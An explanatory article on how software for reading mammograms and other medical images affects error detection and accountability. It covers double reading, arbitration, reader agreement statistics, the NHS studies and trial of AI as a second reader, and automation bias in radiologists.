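# Automated reading of medical images: effects on error detection and accountability in clinics

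## How medical images are read and checked

Automated reading of medical images is the use of software to interpret X-rays, mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), scans and photographs of the retina, which radiologists and other trained staff have long read by eye. Most of this software consists of neural networks, programs that learn to recognise signs of disease from large collections of past images. Some hospitals and screening programmes use it to assist human readers, while others have begun to use it in place of one or all of them. Because human readers miss things and contradict each other, medicine has developed checks on their work, such as second opinions, comparison with older images, reviews of missed cancers and signed reports. These checks may work differently when one of the readers is a program.

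Radiologists call the person who interprets an image its reader. The term now also includes automated readers, which are programs that produce their own assessment of an image, either alongside a human or in place of one.

### From image to report

In a hospital, a doctor requests an image to answer a question, such as whether a patient's cough is caused by pneumonia or whether a feeding tube is in the right place. A radiographer takes the image. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in imaging, studies it together with the doctor's question and any earlier images of the same patient, and writes a report. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings section of the report as covering both what is normal and what is abnormal, including the location and severity of each abnormality and any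 change since the last examination. The radiologist signs the report, so that it is clear who wrote it if an error is found later, and sends it to the referring doctor, who decides what to do next.

A screening programme invites people who have no symptoms, nearly all of them healthy, and the reader mainly decides whether to recall each person (call them back for further tests). In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied 401,682 women screened for breast cancer at 22 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The centres recalled 7.5% of the women who came for the first time and 3.0% of those who had come before.

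Two numbers describe how well a reader performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader leaves unflagged. If 10 of 1,000 screened women have cancer, a reader who recalls 8 of them and 40 of the 990 healthy women has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. Most of the women recalled are healthy, which is normal for screening. Any reader can raise sensitivity by recalling more people, but this lowers specificity. Automated readers typically give each image a score, and the user or the manufacturer sets the balance between the two in advance by choosing the operating threshold, the score above which an image is flagged.

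### How a mistake comes to light

Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate in diagnostic imaging at 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites older work finding that radiologists miss about a third of the significant abnormalities on chest X-rays of patients with confirmed disease. Both figures can be true because many images show nothing wrong and are easy to read correctly, which lowers the error rate across all images. The paper also cites earlier research attributing 60 to 80% of interpretive errors to oversight, where the abnormality is visible but the reader does not see it. A fresh look has a fair chance of catching these errors.

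False alarms and misses are discovered in different ways. After a false alarm, a woman returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy, and learns that she is well. After a miss, she goes home reassured and has no further tests, so the error stays hidden until the disease becomes apparent, unless someone else looks at the image.

The quickest check on a miss is a second reader. In double reading, two readers judge each image, either independently or with the second able to see the first's verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes double reading as the European standard for mammograms and single reading as the norm in the United States. The English programme's manual, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading*, makes double reading mandatory. When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration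 by further readers, and some centres also send every proposed recall to arbitration. A third reader can decide alone, and in England that person must be of consultant level. The European Commission's guideline document on double reading also considers a variant in which the original two readers discuss the case until they agree.

A second reader finds a modest number of additional cancers in absolute terms. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016) compared the two methods using data from 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers, with a sensitivity of 94.8%, while single reading found 137, with a sensitivity of 87.8%. That is 11 more cancers, or about one for every 2,600 women whose images were read twice.

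Second readers are scarcer outside screening because double reading takes twice the labour, so clinics rely more on other checks. Radiologists can compare a new image with earlier ones. A shadow that has not changed in five years is probably harmless, and a radiologist who finds a growing tumour can look back at the previous film and see it there, small and overlooked. Referring doctors can also catch errors. If a patient has a fever and a crackling chest but the X-ray report reads "normal", the doctor has a reason to telephone the radiologist. This check requires somebody who has examined the patient and expects to find something, so it is mostly absent from screening, where the participants feel well.

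Some missed cancers come to light later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The English programme's *Interval cancers explained infographic* reports 8 cancers found by screening and 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. When reviewers go back to the screening images for interval cancers, about 80 in every 100 show no sign of the disease, 13 show subtle changes that most readers would have passed over, and 7 show a cancer that most readers would have caught. The programme's sensitivity therefore depends on which interval cancers count as misses. It is 73% (8 out of 11) if all three count, and about 93% if only the fifth that left some trace on the images count.

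If those reviews find a cancer that other readers think their colleagues should have picked up, it is a notifiable safety incident, and the service should investigate it and offer the woman a formal apology, according to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* explains that the legal basis is the duty of candour, a set of regulations that has bound NHS bodies since November 2014. A national survey found that screening units differ in how they classify interval cancers, so whether a miss counts as an incident can depend on the unit.

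Audit can reveal patterns that no single case would show. Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme*, readers must take part in an external test scheme called PERFORMS or an equivalent, audit their own results regularly and attend meetings with the other specialists who treat the patients. The process also includes reviewing interval cancers, which *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* calls particularly valuable for educating readers. Women in England are screened every three years, so a reader may learn of a miss long after making it.

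### Four degrees of automation

Software can enter this process in four ways, which leave different numbers of people looking at each image.

When software assists a human reader, it marks suspicious spots or drafts the text of a report, and the human still reads every image and signs the report. A miss by the software does no harm if the human looks as carefully as they would have without it. People do not always manage that, and the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better is called automation bias.

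Software can also replace one reader of a pair, so the remaining reader works with a program instead of a colleague with similar training. A human still sees every image, and arbitration still settles disagreements, including those where only the software flagged something.

Sorting cases is a less noticeable step. The software scores each image, and the score determines how soon a person reads it or how many people do. In the second arrangement, one person reads an image with a low score and two people read an image with a high score. The software does not give the patient a diagnosis, but a low score can mean that she doesn't get a second opinion.

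In autonomous reading, the software's result goes out without a human looking at the image. A clinic can limit this to images the software scores as normal and send the rest to radiologists. This version appeals most to hospitals because normal images make up most of the work. It protects patients better from false alarms than from missed abnormalities, because radiologists never see the images the software scores as normal.

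Practice in 2026 still leans towards the first of these arrangements. Knowable Magazine describes tools that draft reports, alert radiologists to urgent images or point out abnormalities, with the radiologist free to overrule them. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of them, or 76.5%, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a separate analysis with the same count. Radiology's share of newly authorised devices fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, although the number of radiology devices kept rising. Lee and Youn point out that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted, and 465 of the radiology devices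 are general software for processing or managing images.

Some hospital executives want to go much further. Mitchell Katz heads NYC Health + Hospitals, an 11-hospital group and the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel discussion on 25 March 2026, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided that hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists* describes his proposal. Software would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would check those it flagged as abnormal. New York State would have to change its rules to allow this. Since American mammograms normally get only one reader, no human would read the ones the software judged normal.

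David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, told the same panel that his system's software was "actually better than human beings" and that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) credits the first remark to Katz, but the fuller account in Radiology Business gives it to Lubarsky.) The second claim is less impressive than it sounds because the error rate depends on how rare cancer is among the women tested. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, three wrong negatives would mean the software missed 5% of the cancers if 60 women had cancer, and 20% if only 15 did.

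Radiologists objected at once. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Doctors Council (2026), speaking for physicians in Katz's own hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but opposed using it to replace them. Katz's argument was about cost and access, which are both problems for safety-net hospitals. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, called the idea a game-changer. Neither side's remarks establish how many cancers AI-only reading would miss or who would notice the misses.

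### How often readers disagree

People judge software against human readers, who are themselves inconsistent, and the simplest measure of their consistency, percentage agreement, is misleading. Suppose two readers each review the mammograms of 1,000 women and recall 50, with 25 women recalled by both. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 women neither recalls, which is 95% agreement. But two readers who each picked 50 women at random would also agree most of the time, because most women are not recalled. The probability that both would recall a given woman is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that neither would is 0.95 × 0.95, so the probability that they would agree by chance is 0.905.

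Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for reader agreement in radiology, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It reflects the readers' disagreement over recalls better than the 95% agreement figure does, since half of each reader's recalls were not shared by the other.

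Readers in real programmes show somewhat better agreement than this invented pair. Quinn and colleagues found that English readers who were blind to each other's results agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, with a kappa of about 0.62 in both groups. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 screens from 2015 to 2020 and found an average kappa of 0.58 across 81 pairings of 11 readers. Kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, though some pairs had only about a hundred cases in common, which makes their values less reliable.

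Quinn and colleagues distrust kappa for this purpose. It falls as recalls become rarer, even when the readers are no less consistent. If each reader had flagged 500 of the 1,000 images, the same 95% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.90, because chance agreement would have been only 50%. In the English data, kappa was higher for returning women with cancer (0.80) than for those without (0.51), although the readers agreed less often about the women with cancer (90.2% against 97.4%). Quinn and colleagues prefer measures that are less sensitive to rarity, such as twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.90 for the invented pair. Kappa is still useful for comparing pairs of readers within one programme, but it is a poor measure for comparing a screening clinic with an emergency department.

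The English tables also show why programmes use arbitration. Among returning women, both readers recommended recall for 7,488, and about a third of these had cancer at that screen or by the next. Only one reader recommended recall for another 8,720, of whom about one in sixteen had cancer over the same period. Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have brought back 16,208 women, about 1.7 times the 9,488 whom the centres recalled after arbitration, and nearly all of the additional women would have been healthy. Recalling only the women flagged by both would have missed 549 with cancer. The arbiter has to find those 549 among the 8,720, and does not always succeed. At least one reader had flagged 3,113 of the women who turned out to have cancer, but the screening round diagnosed only 2,819. In the remaining cases, roughly 300, the diagnosis came later because arbitration overruled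 the reader, the follow-up tests found nothing, or the reader had flagged a different spot.

Reviewers disagree more when the output is a written report. Sharma and colleagues, at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, asked nine radiologists to review reports on 600 chest X-rays, some written by radiologists and some by the team's own software, without knowing which was which. Three reviewers saw each case. Of the 671 faulty sentences and omissions they flagged, 82% were flagged by only one of the three. For the reports written by radiologists, the figure was 85%. Many of the corrections were minor, and reviewers have their own styles, but they also disagreed about serious errors, so an error rate in radiology depends a good deal on who judges the reports. When the three most senior radiologists reviewed the errors that anyone had called critical and decided by majority, the share of radiologist-written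 reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2%.

### When both readers miss

A second reader can catch the first reader's errors only by disagreeing, though an arbiter must then resolve the disagreement. Two copies of the same program, given the same image and threshold, always agree, so their kappa is 1 but neither corrects the other's errors. Giving the second copy a lower threshold would produce some disagreements, but a single copy at the lower threshold would flag exactly the same images.

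Real pairs fall somewhere between that case and complete independence, and a short formula shows how much the position matters. Let m1 be the share of cancers that the first reader misses and m2 the share that the second misses. If the misses were unrelated, the probability that both miss a given cancer would be m1 × m2. They are usually related, since a faint tumour behind dense tissue is hard for everyone. The error correlation, r, measures how far two readers go wrong on the same cases: at 0, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and at 1 the two miss exactly the same cancers. Each miss is a yes-or-no event with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), and the correlation adds r times the product of the two standard deviations:

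probability that both miss = m1 m2 + r √(m1(1 − m1) m2(1 − m2))

As an illustration, two readers check images containing 1,000 cancers, and each alone misses 200 of them (20%). At r = 0, both miss 40, so the second reader catches 160 of the first reader's 200 misses. At r = 0.4, both miss 104 and the second reader catches only 96, though each reader tested alone would still show 80% sensitivity. At r = 1, the case of the two identical programs, the second reader catches none of the 200.

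Estimating r from real data is harder, because nobody knows how many visible cancers went unseen. Among the 5,577 returning women in the English data who had cancer at that screen or by the next, the first reader passed 50%, the second passed 48%, and both passed 2,464 women. Independent readers would both have passed about 1,344, so the formula gives an r of about 0.80. That is surely too high as a measure of shared error, since many of the 2,464 cancers were too small to see at the time or had not yet formed. If one in five of them was visible, a rough guess based on the reviews of interval cancers, r falls to about 0.55 and each reader's miss rate to around 20%. Leaving out all the cancers found later would not solve the problem, because that would remove every joint miss from the data.

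The way a clinic organises its reading can raise r. In Scotland the second reader may see the first reader's opinion before deciding, and de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with partners more experienced than themselves. The records did not show which second readers had looked, but the pattern suggests deference. The study found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers the pair detected, but it had no data on interval cancers, where shared misses would appear.

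Much of the case for pairing a radiologist with software rests on the hope that r, the correlation between their errors, will be low. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. He argued that dropping the radiologists would be wrong because they would find some of the 5% that the program missed. Out of 1,000 nodules, the program alone would miss 50. The program and the radiologist would both miss 5 if their errors were independent, and about 31 if r were 0.4. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, researchers would need to have both read the same cases.

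## Replacing the second mammogram reader in the NHS

Researchers in England have had radiologists and software read the same mammograms, largely because the country is short of radiologists. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. Breast screening needs two trained people to read every mammogram, so using software for the second read could save much of their time.

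Warren and colleagues' paper appeared in *Nature Cancer* on 10 March 2026. On the same day, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reported how well the same program, built by Google, reads mammograms by itself in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Google employees worked on both studies with NHS radiologists and academics. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, replacing the second reader with the program led to many more cancers being found. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when Warren and colleagues had real arbitrators settle disagreements between the program and the first reader.

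In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, Dembrower and colleagues had already tested software as an independent reader in ordinary screening. The study was prospective, meaning that it used new screens instead of old ones, and Kelly and colleagues count it among the studies in which software did at least as well as specialists. There was still a gap in the evidence for England. After a pilot validation of an AI tool on British images, researchers had concluded that the effect of software on arbitrators' decisions needed study.

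### The simulated gain

Kelly and colleagues ran the program on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five English screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It gave each woman a verdict and drew boxes around suspicious areas. The researchers then checked who had developed cancer within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen, and found 2,001 women. The original screen had found 876 of the cancers, 336 were interval cancers, and the next screen found the other 789, which the papers call next-round cancers.

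The program flagged 54.1% of the 2,001 women, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. Both figures look low because many of the later cancers were not yet visible. The program's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's (94.3% against 95.2%). The program flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

The team then simulated the swap by keeping the first reader's recorded decision and replacing the second reader's with the program's. Under the rules of centres that arbitrate every recall, detection rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The new pairing caught 231 cancers that both humans had passed, and missed 40 that the humans had caught. Most cancers in both groups were high-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade (215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40). The swap looks worthwhile, with almost six extra cancers found for each one missed, though the 40 women would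 have been better off under the old arrangement.

Kelly and colleagues ran their simulation on old records, so they could count the cancers that would reach arbitration but could not know what the arbitrators would decide. Their 17.7% gain therefore assumes that arbitrators dismiss no cancers.

### Arbitration by real readers

Warren and colleagues started with 25,000 women from each of two London centres. They excluded 4,354 whose images the program could not process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with inadequate records. The remaining 45,602 women were all included in both arms of the study. The human arm used the recorded verdicts of the two original readers, while the software arm used the first reader's recorded verdict and the program's.

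When the two readings in an arm required arbitration under the centre's own rules, two readers working together made a new decision. Twenty-two accredited readers took part, only one of whom had used AI before. They made 8,732 decisions, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the software arm. They looked at the mammogram and any previous one before seeing what the first two readers had concluded. In the software arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the program's boxes. The decisions did not affect any patients because the women's care had ended long before.

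The study's main test was for non-inferiority, with a margin set in advance that allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the software arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively, so the software arm met the margin on both.

The margin was generous, since 5% of the 723 women with cancer is 36 women, about a tenth of all the cancers that the human arm found. But the result was well within it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.7 points, or about five cancers, to a gain of 3.2 points. For these two centres, the study is good evidence that replacing the second reader need not lower the number of cancers found.

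Replacing the second reader with the program also saved labour. Total screening reads fell by 46% rather than half, because women whose images the program could not process would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the first centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the second, which arbitrates every recall. One likely cause is that the program had no access to the first reader's verdict, whereas human second readers at both centres could see it, according to Kelly and colleagues' description of the services. People who can see a colleague's opinion tend to agree with it, as de Vries and colleagues suspected in Scotland, so some of the extra arbitrations may have arisen because the second opinion was more independent.

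Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by about 40% (36% at one centre and 44% at the other), assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving closer to a third, and Kelly and colleagues arrived at 32% on the same assumption. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so replacing the second reader can save radiographers' time while taking up more time from the scarcer staff who arbitrate.

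The overall result does not show how arbitration affected cancer detection. The counts in this table are calculated from Warren and colleagues' percentages. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two readers recommended recalling the woman.

| Cancers | Total | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | Software arm: flagged | Software arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
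| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the software arm had flagged 17% more cancers than the human arm, almost exactly the gain that Kelly and colleagues simulated. The match is less surprising because both papers include the London services. After arbitration, the difference was under 3%, or nine cancers, which could easily be due to chance. Arbitration reduced sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8% in the software arm and from 15.4% to 5.9% in the human arm. The software had flagged many women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers, but the arbitrators did not recall most of them.

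### Why the arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers

Arbitrators in the software arm decided not to recall 117 women with cancer whom one or both readers had flagged. The program had flagged 93 of these women, of whom 13 had cancers that the original screen found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screening round. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the two studies, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the program's flags in these 93 cases as correct decisions that the panels mistakenly overruled.

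That overstates how well the program did. Expert readers outside the study had marked where the tumour was, or later appeared, in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of the 84, the program put its boxes somewhere else. An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in the boxed area was right about that area, even though the woman had cancer. The program marked the tumour and nothing else in only 24 women. In another 20 it marked the tumour along with other areas, and in the last 4, who had more than one tumour, it found one and missed another.

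The false boxes probably also did harm. The program drew an average of 1.27 of them on each of the 93 cases, compared with 0.12 on the mammograms of healthy women. A reader who finds one box baseless has less reason to take the next one seriously.

Arbitrators also dismissed cases because of earlier images. Three-quarters of the 93 women had a previous mammogram available, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the software arm, and the arbitrators reported that it had changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of those. Google's program does not use previous mammograms. It can therefore mark a shadow that arbitrators dismiss because it looked the same three years earlier, although a slow-growing cancer may also look unchanged.

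The program also gave no reasons for its findings. A human second reader writes an opinion on the worksheet or sketches the suspicious area, which the arbitrators can consider. The program only drew a box, without a score or any indication of whether it had found a lump or a cluster of calcifications, the small calcium deposits that sometimes accompany early cancer. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all cases in the software arm. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the program. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

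Warren and colleagues did not vary the display or withhold the earlier images, so they cannot tell which of these reasons mattered most. The arbitrators also knew which arm each case belonged to, because they could see the boxes on the screen, and they may have held the program to a higher standard than a colleague. Among women with interval or next-round cancers whom either reader had flagged, the arbitrators recalled 41% in the human arm and 25% in the software arm. But the human-arm figure is based on only 51 women, and human readers may have marked the right place more often than the program did.

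The program also added about 20 false alarms for every extra cancer it flagged (roughly 1,400 healthy women and 70 cancers). Arbitrators could not accept most of these flags without sending too many women to the clinics, and they had very little to help them tell which flags were correct. They rejected 74% of the program's flags on healthy women and about 76% of its flags on women with interval or next-round cancers (80 of roughly 105), so for these cancers they did no better than if they had rejected three flags in four at random.

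Simulations that assume a perfect arbitrator can show a gain in cancer detection that disappears in practice. Nearly all the extra cancers the AI flags are on mammograms that a trained reader has already passed. Each disagreement then goes to two more people with similar training, who look at the same faint signs and tend to reach the same conclusion as the first reader.

The arbitrators recalled roughly 140 fewer healthy women in the software arm than in the human arm, so they could have accepted more of the program's flags without causing more false alarms than the human arm did. Warren and colleagues suggest giving them better grounds to accept flags by having the program compare earlier images, name the type of abnormality and show its confidence in each box. Readers could also learn from feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. A more drastic option is to recall women with very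 high scores without arbitration, but this would remove the human check on the mistakes the program scores most highly.

In live use, the 28 dismissed interval cancers would be awkward for the screening service to explain, because a reviewer who went back to the images would find that the software had flagged the woman and two people had overruled it. In 2016, her file might have shown only that neither reader saw anything.

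### Which cancers count as found

These comparisons use a record of who had cancer as their reference standard, and past human decisions shaped that record. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original readers recalled the woman and tests then confirmed the disease. Before arbitration, the two human readers together therefore score 100% on screen-detected cancers, because at least one of them must have flagged every case. The program can at best equal that score. If it alone spots a tumour that was visible in 2016, that tumour counts as an interval or next-round cancer, and only if someone diagnoses it during the follow-up.

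Among those later cancers, the bias instead favours the program. By definition, the original screening detected none of them, so any flag from the program looks like a gain, even one on the wrong part of the breast. In Kelly and colleagues' data, only 58% of the interval cancers that the program flagged had a box on the tumour itself. Some of the other flags may have been luck, since the program also flagged nearly 6% of the women who stayed healthy.

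Warren and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating arbitration for the human arm instead of using the 2016 results. Compared with the historical record, the software arm would have appeared to lose 27 of the 352 screen-detected cancers, but the repeated human arm lost 26 of them. Almost all of the apparent loss therefore came from having new people repeat close decisions rather than from the program.

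Repeating the arbitration cannot reveal cancers that nobody diagnosed. If the program flagged a slow-growing tumour in 2016 and the readers missed it again in 2019, the study counts the flag as a false alarm. Finding such cancers would require recalling and examining the women whom the program flags, which a study of old images cannot do.

### Whether people and software miss the same cancers

Kelly and colleagues found "substantial but incomplete overlap" between the cancers that human readers and the program detected. The first reader missed 56% of the 2,001 cancers, the program missed 46%, and about 40% were missed by both. If their misses were unrelated, that overlap would be about 26%. From these figures, the joint-miss formula gives a rough estimate of 0.6 for the error correlation, compared with about 0.8 for pairs of human readers in the English data of Quinn and colleagues, before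 any correction for invisible tumours.

So the program does seem to be a more independent second reader than a human, but those two numbers may overstate the difference. Invisible tumours raise both numbers, while lucky flags and misplaced boxes lower only the program's, because some cancers it did not really detect are counted as catches. The two datasets also cover different women and different services.

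Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, measured the overlap differently, by correlating radiologists' assessments with a program's scores. Their program was a prize-winning competition entry, not Google's. In their first dataset, from Emory University in Atlanta, the correlation was 0.40 on 119 images with cancer and 0.09 on 271 images without cancer. They call these measures rough because radiologists rate images in only a few grades. A correlation between scores also differs from a correlation between misses, so 0.40 does not contradict the estimate of 0.6.

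Their mathematics helps to explain the extra arbitrations. When a flag from either reader is enough to take a case forward, a pair does best if the readers' scores are weakly correlated on diseased images, so that one catches what the other misses, and strongly correlated on healthy ones, so that their false alarms fall on the same women. If each reader flags 5% of healthy women, the pair flags 5% in total when both pick the same women, but almost 10% when their choices are unrelated. The Emory program had the opposite pattern, with the weaker correlation on healthy images. If Google's program behaves similarly, pairing it with a human would probably lead to more arbitration.

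*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a paired-error audit, which a clinic can use to measure how often its clinicians and a program are wrong on the same cases. The proposal is for doctors who work with language models, but the method also applies to images. Clinicians record their own judgement before they see the program's. The program, with its settings locked, handles the same cases, and evaluators score both against a standard fixed beforehand. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the program wrong, or both wrong.

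The clinic compares the share of cases that both the clinician and the program get wrong with the share expected by chance. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the program in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the program's is 7.5%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a clinic might refuse a program whose shared errors exceed the chance level by more than a fifth.

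Testing whether two readers' errors are independent would take a lot of data. Even a pair whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000, because shared errors are so few that the estimate is imprecise. The test is harder to run in mammography because the errors that matter, missed cancers, occur only among the few women who have cancer. At the rate in Warren and colleagues' sample, collecting 1,000 cancers would take about 63,000 women and more than three years of follow-up. A single screening centre could hardly manage that before buying software, though a national programme could.

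Amoei and colleagues also want the audit repeated with clinicians using the program, because clinicians and the program can make independent errors when measured separately but not when they interact. In London, for example, the program's errors differed usefully from the first reader's, but the clinic got almost no benefit because the arbitrators, who shared the first reader's doubts, made the final decisions. Relying too heavily on the program would also waste this independence, because clinicians would repeat its errors.

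One reason for caution is that AI may miss the same cancers as radiologists. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software-engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance predicted. Later systems might do the same if some inputs are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that cancers radiologists struggle to see on mammograms are difficult for AI as well.

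### The trial of nearly 700,000 women

The NHS is now testing AI as a replacement for the second reader in the EDITH trial, where the readings affect the women's care. The trial's official registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* gives a figure of nearly 700,000 over three years. Recruitment began at Cambridge in November 2026.

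The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arrangements. On some days two people read each mammogram, as they do now. On others one person reads it and software replaces the second reader. On the rest the software reads first, and its score determines whether one or two people read the images. In all three arrangements at least one human reads every mammogram, human arbitrators settle disagreements, and cases with very high scores always go to arbitration. Each centre uses one randomly chosen program. Women can opt out.

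The government has sometimes written as if the trial's result were already known. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), described the technology as enabling one specialist to do the work of two "safely and efficiently", which is what the trial is meant to test. Cambridge University was more careful when recruitment opened, saying that the NHS will change its practice only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the present system, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not be a quick fix for the shortage of radiologists.

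EDITH should be able to settle the disagreement between the two *Nature Cancer* papers. Its investigators will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement. Kelly and colleagues' simulation implies a gain of 1.5 per 1,000, while Warren and colleagues' arbitrators produced a gain of 0.2. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the margin of error on the difference between arms would be roughly 0.5 per 1,000, or somewhat more after allowing for the grouping by clinic day, which is precise enough to tell the two predictions apart. The trial also counts women whose images the software cannot read, whom both earlier studies excluded, so it will measure the arrangement as clinics would use it.

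If the London result holds, the NHS may face a harder decision. The trial's ISRCTN registration sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. It sets no such margin for cancer detection, where the trial tests only for an improvement. Software that found the same number of cancers with far fewer human reads would fail that test but could still be worth using. The registration does not specify how much loss of detection the NHS would accept to save readers' time.

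The trial will reduce the problem with the reference standard but won't remove it. A woman whom only the software flags can now have further tests if the arbitrators agree to recall her, so a cancer that only the software detects can count as found. If they refuse, any cancer she has will stay undetected until symptoms or the next screen reveal it, as in the studies of old images.

For that reason the interval cancer figures matter most, but the investigators plan to run their primary analysis before those figures are available. The first results will therefore show how many cancers each arrangement finds, with little information on how many it misses. The interval cancer figures will come with the final analysis, after the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment takes the full three years, that will be around 2032.

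## How radiologists respond to a wrong machine reading

All three arrangements in the EDITH trial keep at least one human reader for every mammogram, which should protect women against the software's mistakes. That protection is weaker if the software's reading influences the human's. A radiologist who would have found a tumour without the software may miss it when the software marks nothing. Radiologists also sometimes reject correct readings, as when the London arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that Google's program had flagged.

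### Experiments with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the system and its suggestions. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

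| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms almost equally well when the machine's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of the mammograms right. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

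*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate, 12 in 40, was high. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. The figures also include no comparison with unaided reading, so part of the gap between good and bad advice may come from good advice helping.

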